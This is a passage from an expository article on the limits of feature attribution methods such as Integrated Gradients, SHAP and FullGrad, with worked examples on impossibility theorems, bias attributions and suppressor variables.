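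The proof starts from the fact that, with $d$ features, the linear function in a region has $d+1$ parameters but the map has only $d$ scores. Two different linear functions must therefore share a map. At every input in the region, the rule would have to return the outputs of both functions, which is impossible because they differ at some of those inputs.

If the heat map must vary continuously with the parameters, two different functions must sometimes share the same heat map, because a continuous function from $d+1$ numbers to $d$ numbers must give some different inputs the same output. Without continuity, counting the numbers is not enough to prove this, because a score could hide the bias in its digits, for instance by interleaving the weight 2.5 and the bias 7.1 to make 27.51. Any practical method should be continuous in the parameters at least within a region.

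Srinivas and Fleuret also note exceptions. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient and the input are enough to recover the output, since $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$. The second version also poses no problem if the input and baseline lie in the same linear region, because the bias cancels from the difference between their outputs.

To illustrate the conflict, they use a function of two features with a zero baseline. Their function jumps at the borders between its regions, so no ReLU network computes it, but a continuous function gives the same scores:

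$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0,x_1-1) - 2\max(0,x_2-1) .$$

When both features are above 1, this equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature as to the second. Integrated Gradients gives:

| Input | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The ranking of the features reverses between the first input and the last, although the network computes the same linear function at all three. This happens because the scores still include the part of the path below 1, where the second feature had the larger effect. Neither ranking is wrong, since the scores measure how much each feature contributed along the path from the baseline, while the gradient measures the effect of a small change at the current input.

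Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to give scores to the biases as well:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f^\top x + \nabla_b f^\top b .$$

In the example, wherever both features exceed 1, the gradient is (3, 1) and the two biases of −1 contribute −2 and 2. These numbers satisfy both requirements, but they don't form a map with one score per feature. To draw a heat map, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values and rescale, then add the bias terms of the convolutional layers to gradient × input. They call the result FullGrad and acknowledge that, as a map with one score per feature, it cannot satisfy both requirements either.

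FullGrad did well on ImageNet images, where removing its lowest-scoring pixels changed the output less than removing those of any other method compared. On the task of turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, it did worse than a version that kept the signs. The best way to compress the full set of scores into a picture therefore depends on what the user wants to do with it.

### Worst cases and typical models

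The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns guarantees over a whole class of models. It does not imply that scores and local behaviour are unrelated among the models that someone actually encounters. A random example shows the difference. Divide the stretch from baseline to input into $n$ equal pieces and give each piece an independent slope from a normal distribution with mean zero. The score has the sign of the average slope, while the local question concerns only the last slope. The correlation between the two is $1/\sqrt n$, and their signs agree with probability

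$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt n} .$$

| Number of pieces | Score has the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 20 | 57% |
| 100 | 53% |

With two pieces, the sign of the score matches the sign of the last slope for three-quarters of the models. The theorem still applies, because any score is compatible with both a positive and a negative last slope. With 100 pieces, the score is almost useless for predicting that sign, even on average. Only measurements can show which of these cases a trained network resembles. The experiments on trained networks suggest that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to uninformative for the two tasks tested.

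A complete map still supports some conclusions. If the method satisfies the dummy axiom, a nonzero score proves that the model's output depends on the feature somewhere. In a network without biases, the gradient does not change along the line from a zero baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients equals gradient × input. When a feature's value is positive, its score therefore has the same sign as the local slope. The theorem does not cover a class containing only such networks, because they cannot compute the functions used in its proof.

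No published reply seems to dispute the theorem. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends imperfect methods in general. It criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on explanation methods until their targets are perfectly defined. This defence is reasonable when a map is used to suggest features for closer study, since querying the model can then correct a misleading score. It is weaker when the map itself is the evidence, as when a lender uses one to tell an applicant which change would help.

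### Restricting the models or changing the explanation

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows the set of models a user must consider. The user starts with a class of possible functions and keeps those that agree with the model's prediction at the input. The user then rules out functions that would have produced a different explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative only if this last step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, rather than just removing some functions. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

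By this definition, even the gradient is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. It fixes the value and slope at one point, but the function can bend right next to that point and take almost any values elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative for the class of all decision trees. The gradient becomes informative for functions with small slopes and curvature, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees.

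In the one-feature example, suppose a curvature limit keeps the slope from changing by more than $\kappa$ per unit between 0 and 1. The slope at 1 then differs from the average slope by at most $\kappa/2$, so a score of 1 guarantees that the output is rising at the input if $\kappa$ is below 2. The network that rises to 2 and then falls to 1 violates any such limit, because its slope jumps from 4 to −2.

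Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of deep networks and large random forests provide no tangible information about the model unless the developer also discloses something about the model's simplicity or stability. This goes too far if it means the explanations never correlate with the behaviour of trained models. Training does not produce arbitrary differentiable functions, and the random-slope example shows that a score can be informative on average without giving a guarantee. But the conclusion holds for an auditor who knows nothing else about the model and needs certainty. As a remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input, not just at a single point.

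*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. It claims that one group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even for very simple functions. By contrast, it describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as relying on complex functions with many linear pieces. This contrast is overstated, since two ReLUs were enough to produce the opposite slopes in the first table. Scoring groups can still help with a problem that Srinivas and Fleuret mention. Removing any one pixel of a bicycle wheel changes nothing, but removing the whole wheel may prevent recognition.

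Correlated features also cause trouble when a developer retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. If two correlated features can replace each other, equally good models may differ in which one they mainly rely on. A ranking faithful to each model must then reverse the two features between models, so no ranking that orders every pair can be both faithful and stable. They report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 per cent, but produced ties between interchangeable features.

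They use "complete" to mean that a method ranks all features, not that its scores sum to the output. They also misstate the earlier theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients satisfies both, and the theorem is about what a user can conclude from methods that do.

A heat map can also describe the model correctly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Suppose the first feature is a signal plus noise, the second is the noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first to recover the signal. With a signal of 3 and noise of 2, the input is (5, 2), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (5, −2). The model uses the second feature, although that feature has no statistical association with the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and the plain gradient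 among the methods that give nonzero scores to such features, known as suppressor variables. A doctor who read the score of −2 as evidence that the second measurement is related to a disease would be wrong.
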